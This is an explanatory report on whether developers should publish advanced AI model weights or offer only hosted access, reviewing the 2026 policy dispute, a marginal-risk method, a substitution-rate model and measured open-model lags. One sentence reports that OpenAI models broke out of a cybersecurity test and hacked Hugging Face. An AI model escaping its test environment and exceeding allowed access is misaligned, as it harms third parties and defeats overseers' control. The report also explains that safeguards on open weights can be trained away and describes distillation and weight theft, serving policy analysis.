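# Open or closed release of advanced AI: how to analyze the scenarios and when each policy wins

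## What a release decision is, and who disagrees about it

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consist mainly of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training a leading model is expensive and difficult, but copying one only requires copying a file. After training, the developer therefore has to decide whether to publish the file, keep it and offer the model as an online service, or give it to some people before others.

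Open weights are a model's trained parameters, published for anyone to download, run and modify. Hosted access means using a model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor use, refuse requests and withdraw the model. Many writers call this "closed" or "controlled" access, but "closed" can be broader. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, also applies it to models that nobody outside the company can use.

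### What changes when people can download a model

A user of a hosted model sends requests over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and return the answers. The developer can therefore log or block any request, close the account behind it, or replace the model for all users at once. Hosting also has drawbacks for users. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical comparison of release policies, notes that the provider may see prompts and outputs, and that prices or eligibility rules may exclude some people.

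Open-weight use is hard to count because a downloaded model runs on its user's machines and leaves no record with the developer. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarizes a congressional report of November 2026 that relied partly on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. In August, 60 percent of OpenRouter's American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes the use of such models by companies that run them on their own servers.

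The owner can also retrain the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model by fine-tuning Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Some hosted services also offer fine-tuning, but the developer sets the terms. Airbnb told the congressional investigators that proprietary models gave it only "limited flexibility".

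Retraining can also be misused. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. Because those refusals depend on the weights, anyone who can change the weights can train them away. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writes that users can often remove safeguards easily. People also find ways around the refusals of hosted models, but the provider can fix the weakness for everyone once it learns of it.

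Refusals sometimes block legitimate users. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in with a commercial hosted model, but the provider's guardrails blocked the work, so Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

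A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see who uses the model or for what. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and it cannot take the model back because copies sit on machines it does not know about. Irreversibility refers to the fact that nobody can recall published weights, together with the expected loss that follows from it. A developer that starts with hosted access can still publish the weights later.

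Commey counts irreversibility as a separate one-time loss that excludes ordinary misuse, so that the same harm isn't counted twice. Hosted access can also cause a one-time loss, for example if an intruder compromises the provider or the service fails for everyone at once. Commey sets that loss to zero in the baseline and varies it in other runs of the model.

### Four release policies

"Open or closed" is too coarse for most real decisions, because a developer also chooses who gets the model first, how long others wait and which safeguards come with it. Commey reduces the range to four policies:

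- Hosted access. The developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through its service, with or without an approval process.
- A defender-first window followed by release. Selected defenders, such as the maintainers of widely used software, get the model at once. The developer publishes the weights at a date it has committed to in advance.
- Open weights with safeguards. The developer publishes immediately, and the published version has default protections such as trained refusals.
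- Open weights with minimal restriction. The developer publishes immediately and leaves most of those protections out.

Commey assumes that a sophisticated adversary, such as a state or a large criminal group with the means to remove safeguards, gets the same benefit from both immediate releases. The two releases differ in how they affect opportunistic attackers and legitimate users. Opportunistic attackers act only when a capable tool is cheap and easy to get, so a default refusal may put them off, but it also gets in the way of legitimate users.

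A company can follow different policies for different models. OpenAI sells hosted access to its strongest models and has published the weights of others.

### Weights, data, code and research

A developer can also publish the training data, the code, or a description of how it built the model. The weights alone are enough to use, adapt or misuse the model. Access to the training data may help outsiders explain the model's outputs. CSET points out that replicating the model typically requires nearly all of its components and knowledge of the development process. Research papers help rivals build their own models, which takes longer than downloading one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's analysis of openness in AI covers shared science and source code as well as finished systems, so its conclusions do not automatically apply to a decision about weights.

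The phrase "open source" causes confusion. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* reserves it for models whose developers also provide training data and code. CSET ties it to the ten criteria that define open-source software, which a model can fail because of its licence alone, as Meta's Llama 2 did. Licences for open weights range from permissive to fairly demanding. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, quoted in Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to display the model's name. A law-abiding company would comply with such a term, but it does very little to restrain a criminal. Whether the weights have been released therefore matters most for questions of misuse, so Commey holds the release of data and training code fixed.

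### Three releases and their timing

GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI, is the standard example of a staged release. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version at first. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. The gaps between releases gave the company time to look for misuse. By contrast, OpenAI announced gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, and published the weights on the same day in August 2025.

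Kimi K3 falls between these. Moonshot AI opened hosted access on July 16, 2026 and promised the full weights by July 27. Willison noted on July 27 that they were out, while *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) dates them to July 26, so the gap was eleven days or perhaps ten. Anyone could use the hosted model in the meantime, so this was not a defender-first window. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) attributes the wait to technical preparation for the rollout with hosting partners and open-source maintainers. A delay before publication protects people only if particular defenders have the model and use it during that time.

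People may also be unable to use a model on the day it is published. K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download, far too large to run on an ordinary computer, though other open-weight models are small enough for a personal device. Commey therefore counts access to a model like K3 from the day a given group has both the file and the means to run it. That day can come much earlier for a state agency than for a volunteer software maintainer.

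### The dispute of 2026

The argument about open weights is older than K3. The White House asked for comment on models with widely available weights in an October 2023 executive order. CSET warned at the time against sorting people into two camps, noting that some who favor opening today's models may oppose opening stronger ones later.

K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, which made the question urgent in Washington. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it suspected of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

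On July 24 a group of technology companies replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune counted 25 signatories on the first day, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic never signed. Microsoft has since closed the list and reports more than 270 names on it.

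Much of the signatories' case is economic. With open weights, a startup or a university can build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. More companies compete, and customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. The signatories also argue that open models improve safety. Defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use, and outside researchers can examine an open model and find its flaws. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and reliance on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories ask the US government to fund computing power and shared datasets, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and sweeping limits on distillation.

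In Anthropic's reply on July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models stronger than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, since the worst case may be a model that a laboratory trains in secret for the Chinese army. His second fear is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may carry more risk than closed models here, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

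Amodei instead supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate out of self-interest, at least on biological weapons.

The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. Both accept that published weights cannot be recalled, and the signatories write that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Both also want targeted legal measures against improper distillation. Amodei rejects two claims he attributes to the letter, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where he worries that a capable model could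 help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. But he somewhat overstates the letter. The signatories wrote that openness "may be" among the most important paths to safety, and that open models broaden defensive capability, which is a weaker claim than that defenders benefit more than attackers.

The remaining disagreement is largely about when evidence is required. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Irreversibility favors testing, because if harm is first demonstrated after publication, people already have copies of the model. But a mandatory test can also work as a ban. If the regulator fails every capable model whose safeguards someone can remove, almost no capable open-weight model will pass, whatever its benefits. Masnick (2026) made a charge of this kind in *Anthropic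 Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, arguing that Anthropic opposes a ban in name while wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. The charge is hard to judge because Amodei does not say in his statement what a model would have to do to pass.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and thousands of companies running their own models would buy considerably more than a handful of hosted providers, according to The State of AI, a commentary site. Nvidia also has an interest in selling to China, which Amodei wants to stop. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, before the administration allowed some of those sales. DoorDash, another signatory, uses Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic sells hosted access and competes with cheaper open models. AI Central's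 *Cui Bono* points out that chip controls and action against distillation would protect what companies like Anthropic have invested in training. Amodei concedes that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. Google and OpenAI also sell mostly closed models, yet they signed, so commercial interest is a weak predictor of which side a company takes, and it does not show which side is right.

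By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had made only a small correction to its statement, on July 28. But Guillaume Princen, who runs its business outside the United States, spoke more bluntly on October 14, saying that with open models "by definition, there's more risk", as Bergen and Mackenzie reported in *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks*. His claim is hard to reconcile with Amodei's position that testing should establish whether open models add risk.

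Policy proposals have shifted toward producing American open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving leading laboratories an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The November congressional report also recommends building a domestic alternative to the Chinese models, though Uren finds the report vague about the specific security risks those models pose.

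### The questions an analysis has to answer

Neither the signatories nor Amodei measured the quantities on which their disagreement turns. To rank the four policies for a particular model, an analyst needs answers to these questions:

1. Whose access would a release change, compared with what they could already use, and over what period?
2. If the developer withholds the model, how soon does each group get an adequate version some other way, and what slows that down?
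3. Once a capability is widely available, do attackers or defenders gain more from it?
4. Can selected defenders who get the model early put protections in place before attackers have it too?
5. How much misuse do safeguards prevent on open and on hosted models, and how much legitimate work do they obstruct?
6. What do people gain from openness, and what does closedness cost them, including through the concentration of power in a few companies?
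7. How do races between developers, the possible loss of control over advanced systems, and the difficulty of correcting a mistake late change the answer?
8. With all of these estimates combined, which policy comes out best, and how far would an estimate have to move before another one did?

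## Choosing the comparison: which people, which alternatives, which period

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a criminal can already do the same damage with a search engine or another company's model, publishing one more model changes little for that criminal. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a method for assessing open models around this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their method allows several comparisons, including with web search, older software and hosted models, and the choice can change the result for the same model.

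*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a March 2026 trial that tested novices' knowledge of biosecurity. Those with access to leading AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know how much they would help people who already have hosted models. The trial doesn't measure this, because it compared AI models, including hosted ones such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with internet search.

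Another possible comparison is with open-weight models that are already available. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it tested the larger of the two models on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Zhang reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and that DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, both already available for download, did about as well. Compared with those two, gpt-oss added little on this test, though it may have added much more compared with web search. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

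Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, compare a new open model with the best closed ones. They work at Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They recommend outside audits and the most intensive testing if the new model is more capable than the best closed models, standard tests if it matches them, and lighter checks if it is well below them. But a closed model is an alternative only for people who can get it to do the task. If it reliably refuses attackers, an open model of the same ability could add a lot to what they can do. Safeguards on hosted models sometimes fail, however, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted release is safe.

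### Six steps for assessing a kind of misuse

Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment of any particular misuse into six steps:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who would do so with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens, or could happen, without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal.
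4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defenses.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, including by using the new models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on topics from phishing to biological weapons, against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open models increase the risk to society, though being incomplete does not make them wrong.

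The authors also worked through two cases. One was the automated search for software flaws, where they judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks, and defenders could use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models. But they were writing in February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly shift the balance. An analyst in 2026 would have to check both assumptions again.

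They reached the opposite verdict on sexual images made of people without their consent, judging the marginal risk considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but someone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and others can then use it without much skill. A hosted service can block such requests, whereas many open image models run on a laptop or a phone. There were also real cases of harm. They thought it was too late to stop the general models from spreading but considered action against specially tailored models feasible.

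Even a complete assessment does not settle a release decision. The method has acknowledged limits. It does not weigh the risks against the benefits, account for what is lost by withholding a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of. Evidence is also scarce. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a paper on technical safeguards, says it is unclear how much risk open models will pose compared with closed ones.

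### When each release looks harmless beside the last

The main objection to marginal risk is that the baseline moves. Once a developer publishes a model, what people can do with it becomes part of the baseline for the next developer's model. Suppose each release raises expected harm by 5 percent over the last. Each increase looks small, but after ten releases expected harm is 63 percent higher than at the start. Tse and colleagues give a similar warning, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts.

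One reply is to keep a fixed reference point as well as the moving one. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the threshold for release. Such a review would detect the 63 percent, provided someone has decided how much total risk is acceptable.

Another reply is that defenses may improve too. Tse and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and they consider the same model less risky in a more resilient society. For example, a biological capability is less useful to an attacker if companies that synthesize DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences. Total harm could then stay level while capabilities rise, but only if defenses improve fast enough, which an analyst would have to show for each kind of harm.

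The strength of the objection depends on who is deciding. A single developer that cannot influence its rivals should compare the world with its release to the world without it, because withholding its model would not remove the earlier ones. A government deciding whether all developers may publish should compare the world with all ten releases to a world with none, so the relevant figure is 63 percent. A developer large enough to set an example for others is somewhere in between.

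### Three groups of people, and finer divisions

Even with the right baseline, a single figure for marginal risk covers people with very different alternatives, so Commey separates three groups. Sophisticated adversaries can steal weights, distill a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or turn to a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers rarely try any of these. Dispersed defenders are the many people, such as volunteer software maintainers, who protect exposed systems. They know their own systems well but often lack the routes to a model that sophisticated adversaries have.

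An average across these groups can hide who is delayed most by withholding a model. Suppose people take a year on average to find an equivalent. If adversaries need three months and defenders twenty-one, withholding mostly delays defenders. Swapping those figures would leave the average at a year, but withholding would then mostly delay adversaries.

The groups also affect one another. Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels of skill and resources, from ordinary users to organizations comparable to a model developer, and stress that what one level produces can reach the others. A professional team can strip the safeguards from an open model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. An opportunistic attacker may therefore gain from a release without the skill to modify the model.

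Zhang, whose paper began as a master's project at Tsinghua University, offers a finer classification of attackers. It has six attributes:

- technical sophistication, from typing prompts into an existing service to expanding what the field thinks possible;
- prior knowledge of the relevant domain, such as virology;
- organizational capacity, from a lone actor to an institution;
- infrastructure, from public resources to large dedicated facilities;
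- money, from under 1,000 dollars to over 10 million;
- time, from under a day to more than six months.

Infrastructure has four levels and each of the others has five, which allows 12,500 combinations. Zhang describes two of them in detail. One is a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, with little money but several months to spare and access to a university laboratory. The other is a group of five criminals who have more money and technical skill but know little about their targets and want a quick payoff. A label such as "moderately capable" would fit both, but the researcher mainly needs a model's help with planning and logistics, while the criminals need it for information about their targets.

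The classification is hard to apply. Zhang writes that the researcher has barely used AI beyond basic consumer services, but assigns this person the second level of technical sophistication, which is for people who run models themselves. The difference matters a lot when deciding whether to release weights, because someone who can only use a consumer service gains nothing directly from being able to download them.

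Developers' descriptions of attackers are often much vaguer. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve companies. Magic, a small developer, specified an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and a million dollars of computing power. Amazon wrote only of "a non-subject matter expert" in its passage on weapons, and several companies described no attacker at all. Zhang also found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published no descriptions of attackers. As Zhang points out, if two companies assume different attackers, their estimates of marginal risk are not comparable because they use different baselines.

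### A constant chance of finding a substitute

Commey calculates who is delayed when a capability is withheld. A substitute is another way to get an adequate version of that capability, such as a rival's model, a copy or stolen weights. Whether a version is adequate depends on the task, since a model may be able to find software flaws but not to carry out an intrusion on its own.

Commey assumes that a group without a substitute has the same chance of finding one in the next month, however long it has been looking. The substitution rate, λ, is the expected number of substitutes arriving per year. The baseline rate is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average wait, 1/λ, is about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders. Commey chose these rates for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

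If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, the rates for those routes add. Adversaries might have a rate of 0.50 per year from rival releases, 0.30 from distillation and 0.15 from theft, for a total of 0.95. Security that ended theft would lower the total to 0.80 and lengthen the average wait from 1.05 to 1.25 years.

If the rate λ is constant, the probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). For adversaries, this probability is 0.39 after one year, so they have a 61 percent chance of having found one by then.

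The assumption simplifies the mathematics but is crude. It implies that a team that has spent eleven months copying a model is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. Commey also assumes that a group has either an adequate substitute or nothing, and that the groups' waiting times are independent, although one foreign release could supply them all on the same day.

### When withholding favors adversaries

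Commey's first result concerns the time each group spends with the capability if the developer withholds the model. Earlier access counts for more than later access, so Commey multiplies access at time t by e^(−ρt), where ρ is a discount rate, set at 0.35 a year in the baseline. A group that finds a substitute at time T keeps it from then on, and adding up its discounted access after T gives e^(−ρT)/ρ. T is random, and with a constant rate the average value of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ). The group's expected discounted access is therefore:

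A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

A rises with λ because λ/(λ + ρ) approaches 1 as λ grows. So if the developer withholds the model, adversaries get more discounted access than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. With the baseline rates, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90. Immediate release would give each group the same 2.86 discounted years (1/ρ).

This does not mean the developer should publish, because withholding does delay adversaries. Release would add 0.95 discounted years for defenders, but also 0.77 for adversaries. The result is also an average, and at these rates defenders would still find a substitute before adversaries 42 percent of the time.

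### What a release adds by a given date

Policymakers often have a particular date in mind, such as a year from now. Commey's second result gives the capability a release adds for each group by that date. Without the release, a group has a substitute after t years with probability 1 − e^(−λt). With immediate release it has the model for certain, assuming that it can run it. The release therefore raises the probability by e^(−λt). If the capability has usefulness q to the group, the release adds, on average:

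q × e^(−λt)

The table gives this amount for Commey's baseline rates, with q set to 1 for everyone. Opportunistic attackers have a rate of about zero because they hardly look for substitutes.

| Time after release | Sophisticated adversaries (λ = 0.95) | Defenders (λ = 0.70) | Opportunistic attackers (λ ≈ 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79 | 0.84 | about 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | about 1 |
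| 3 years | 0.06 | 0.12 | about 1 |

At one year, the release adds half of the capability for defenders and 39 percent of it for sophisticated adversaries. Most of those adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. If the capability is equally useful to both groups, the one that finds substitutes more slowly always gains more. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly all of the capability at every date.

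Commey gives two counterexamples to the idea that release mainly helps defenders. In one, defenders are faster, with a rate of 1.5 compared with 0.2 for adversaries. After a year, the release adds 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders, so adversaries gain about 3.7 times as much. This could happen if the developer already gives most defenders access to a comparable hosted model while keeping adversaries out.

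In the other counterexample, adversaries find substitutes faster, at a rate of 2 against 0.5 for defenders, but the capability is five times as useful to them. After a year the release still adds more for adversaries (5 × e^(−2), or 0.68) than for defenders (e^(−0.5), or 0.61). An analyst therefore needs to know how much each group can do with the capability, as well as which group finds substitutes faster.

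### How the period and the list of people change the verdict

The second counterexample depends on the choice of a one-year period. After two years, the release adds 0.09 for adversaries and 0.37 for defenders, so defenders gain more. They start to gain more than adversaries at about 13 months.

The same happens with Commey's baseline, where the capability is slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). After three months the release adds 0.87 for adversaries and 0.80 for defenders. After a year it adds 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, with the order switching at about seven months. Two analysts who agree on every number could therefore disagree about whom the release helps more if one looks three months ahead and the other a year.

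A distant date also makes releases look safer than they are. In the table, the release adds only 0.06 for sophisticated adversaries after three years, because by then they would almost certainly have a substitute. But the release gives them the model from the first day, so over those three years they gain, on average, about one extra year with the capability, and they could do a great deal of harm in that year. An analyst worried about early attacks should add up access over the whole period, as in Commey's first result.

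Leaving out a group can also change the verdict. Commey multiplies each group's gain by the good or harm that a unit of capability does in its hands, then adds the expected loss from irreversibility to the harms. Suppose that a unit does as much good with defenders as it does harm with sophisticated adversaries, and set irreversibility aside. If only these two groups are counted, the release does more good than harm after a year, by 0.50 to 0.39. But opportunistic attackers gain a full unit. If that unit does more than about 11 percent as much harm with them as it would with sophisticated adversaries, the total harm exceeds the good.

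Now suppose that the only sophisticated adversary is a state that already has an equivalent model. The release adds nothing to what that state can do, and the threshold for opportunistic attackers rises from 11 to 50 percent. Commey's full comparison also includes benefits outside security, but even with this simpler version, an analyst reaches opposite verdicts on the same model depending on which attackers the analysis includes.

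Treating all defenders as one group can also mislead. Suppose half of them are large companies with a substitution rate of 1.20 and half are volunteers with a rate of 0.20. Their average rate is still 0.70, but after a year the release adds 0.30 for the companies and 0.82 for the volunteers, an average of 0.56 instead of the 0.50 in the table. When defenders or adversaries differ in how fast they find substitutes, using the group's average rate underestimates what a release adds and hides that most of the gain goes to the slowest.

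## Estimating how fast a withheld capability spreads, and what slows it

The substitution rates in Commey's baseline are illustrative. To estimate the actual rates, an analyst has to identify which routes lead to a comparable capability, how long each takes and what could slow it. The evidence on one route, the publication of a rival's weights, is decent because release dates are public. The evidence on the others is mostly scattered cases.

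### Five routes to a substitute

A rival can develop a comparable model independently, and with less computation than the first developer needed. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is about eleven times as high, though Epoch labels that figure speculative. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index of general capability, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5.

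Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a laboratory with little compute (processing power) to keep up with richer rivals. It can improve its algorithms and data faster than they do, copy their innovations, or use their models, for example by training on text those models generate.

Restricting the supply of chips is the main way to slow independent development, and the United States has done this since October 2022. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* recounts how DeepSeek still came close to OpenAI's o1 with its R1 model, using less sophisticated chips. It also quotes Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, who warns that efficiency cannot replace raw compute at the frontier. Both points can be right, but a rival seeking a withheld capability only has to match what someone has already built, and chip controls hinder that less than they hinder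 taking the lead.

Distillation, or training on a hosted model's outputs, can begin the day the service opens. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many months distillation saves them.

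Developers can slow distillation by closing suspicious accounts and hiding the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic described stronger defenses in October 2026, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with such measures. Hiding the reasoning also keeps it from honest customers. No defense can be complete, because a provider has to show customers some output.

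A thief gets the whole model at once, possibly before its developer has released it in any form. There is no good public basis for estimating how often models are stolen, since a victim may not notice the theft and a thief has little reason to announce it. Leaks are easier to see. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

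A developer can slow the theft of a model's weights by capping outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them. Copying 1.56 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3, takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second but two weeks at 10 megabits per second, which leaves more time to notice the theft. A cap would not stop an employee with a hard drive, so the developer also has to limit who can reach the machines.

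People a developer excludes can also buy access through an intermediary, such as a reseller or another account holder. This may be the fastest route because the model is already running. But the provider can still monitor and refuse requests, so they can use the model only for what the provider allows.

Identity checks, the obvious way to control intermediaries, proved limited in June 2026. On June 12 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. Fable returned on July 1 with additional safeguards, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, while Mythos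 stayed limited to approved American institutions. A provider that cannot verify a customer's nationality will also struggle to recognize a criminal group behind a reseller.

The remaining route is a foreign open release. Unlike the others, it supplies every group on the same day, including people who were not looking for a substitute. The developer that withholds its model has almost no influence over such a release, except by making it harder for the foreign laboratory to distill or steal the model.

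These routes overlap. If a laboratory distills a hosted model and then publishes the resulting model, an analyst could count that one event as distillation, independent development and an open release. Adding the three rates, as Commey's formula does for independent routes, would overestimate how fast the capability spreads.

Closing one route also changes how hard people pursue the others. In Commey's model, each group chooses how much effort to put into finding a substitute, at a cost that grows with the square of the effort. The equations imply that a group tries harder when its other routes slow down, because it then has more to gain from extra effort. Better security against theft would therefore lengthen the wait, but by less than if the group's effort stayed the same.

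### How far open models trail closed ones

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in any model and its first appearance in an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated that the lag averaged four months from January 1 to May 28, 2026, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

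Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It used a generous test, counting an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher best estimate, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a best estimate of 151.6, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, a closed Google model that was then five months old. But the uncertainty around each score spans several points, so K2.6 may well have been as good.

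Both figures may be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers focus more on improving public scores, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private benchmarks and found that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that tests can also overstate the gap, because some testers run open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

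*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

Part of that estimate comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. Their difficulty ranges from the level of a technically trained beginner to that of an expert with over ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

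AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack on their own. One test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models on cyber tasks.

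AISI treats the attack simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It is also hard to tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

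A lag measured in the past may not hold after a sudden advance. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps yet in cyber capability, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warns that its estimate of the lag does not predict when open models will match them. Kimi K3, an open model released in July, did not match them. It beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses Epoch's cyber index to give a later estimate for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

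The estimated lag can depend as much on the test as on the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind overall, according to The National Law Review, while AISI found a five-month lag on its narrow cyber tasks.

Reports from late 2026 differ on whether the lag behind the frontier is growing. Tom's Hardware projected in November that the lag of Chinese models could grow from three to six months to as much as nine, partly because of the action against distillation. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* described a narrowing gap after Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and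 Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Some of this disagreement arises because one estimate measures the gap in points and the other measures it in time. Tom's Hardware reports that K3.1 Pro scores 47 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, while the leading closed model scores 65. That 18-point gap can still be a short lag in days if the closed models pulled ahead only recently. The lag matters more for a release decision because it helps in estimating how long withholding a model can delay anyone.

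### Turning a lag into a rate

An average wait of four months, or a third of a year, corresponds to a substitution rate of 3 a year. The table converts several lags to rates and gives the chance that a group still has no substitute after six months and after a year.

| Average wait | Basis | Rate per year | No substitute after 6 months | No substitute after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch AI, overall capability | 3.0 | 22% | 5% |
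| 7 months | AISI, upper end for cyber | 1.7 | 42% | 18% |
| 9 months | Tom's Hardware, projection | 1.3 | 51% | 26% |
| 12.6 months | Commey's baseline for adversaries | 0.95 | 62% | 39% |

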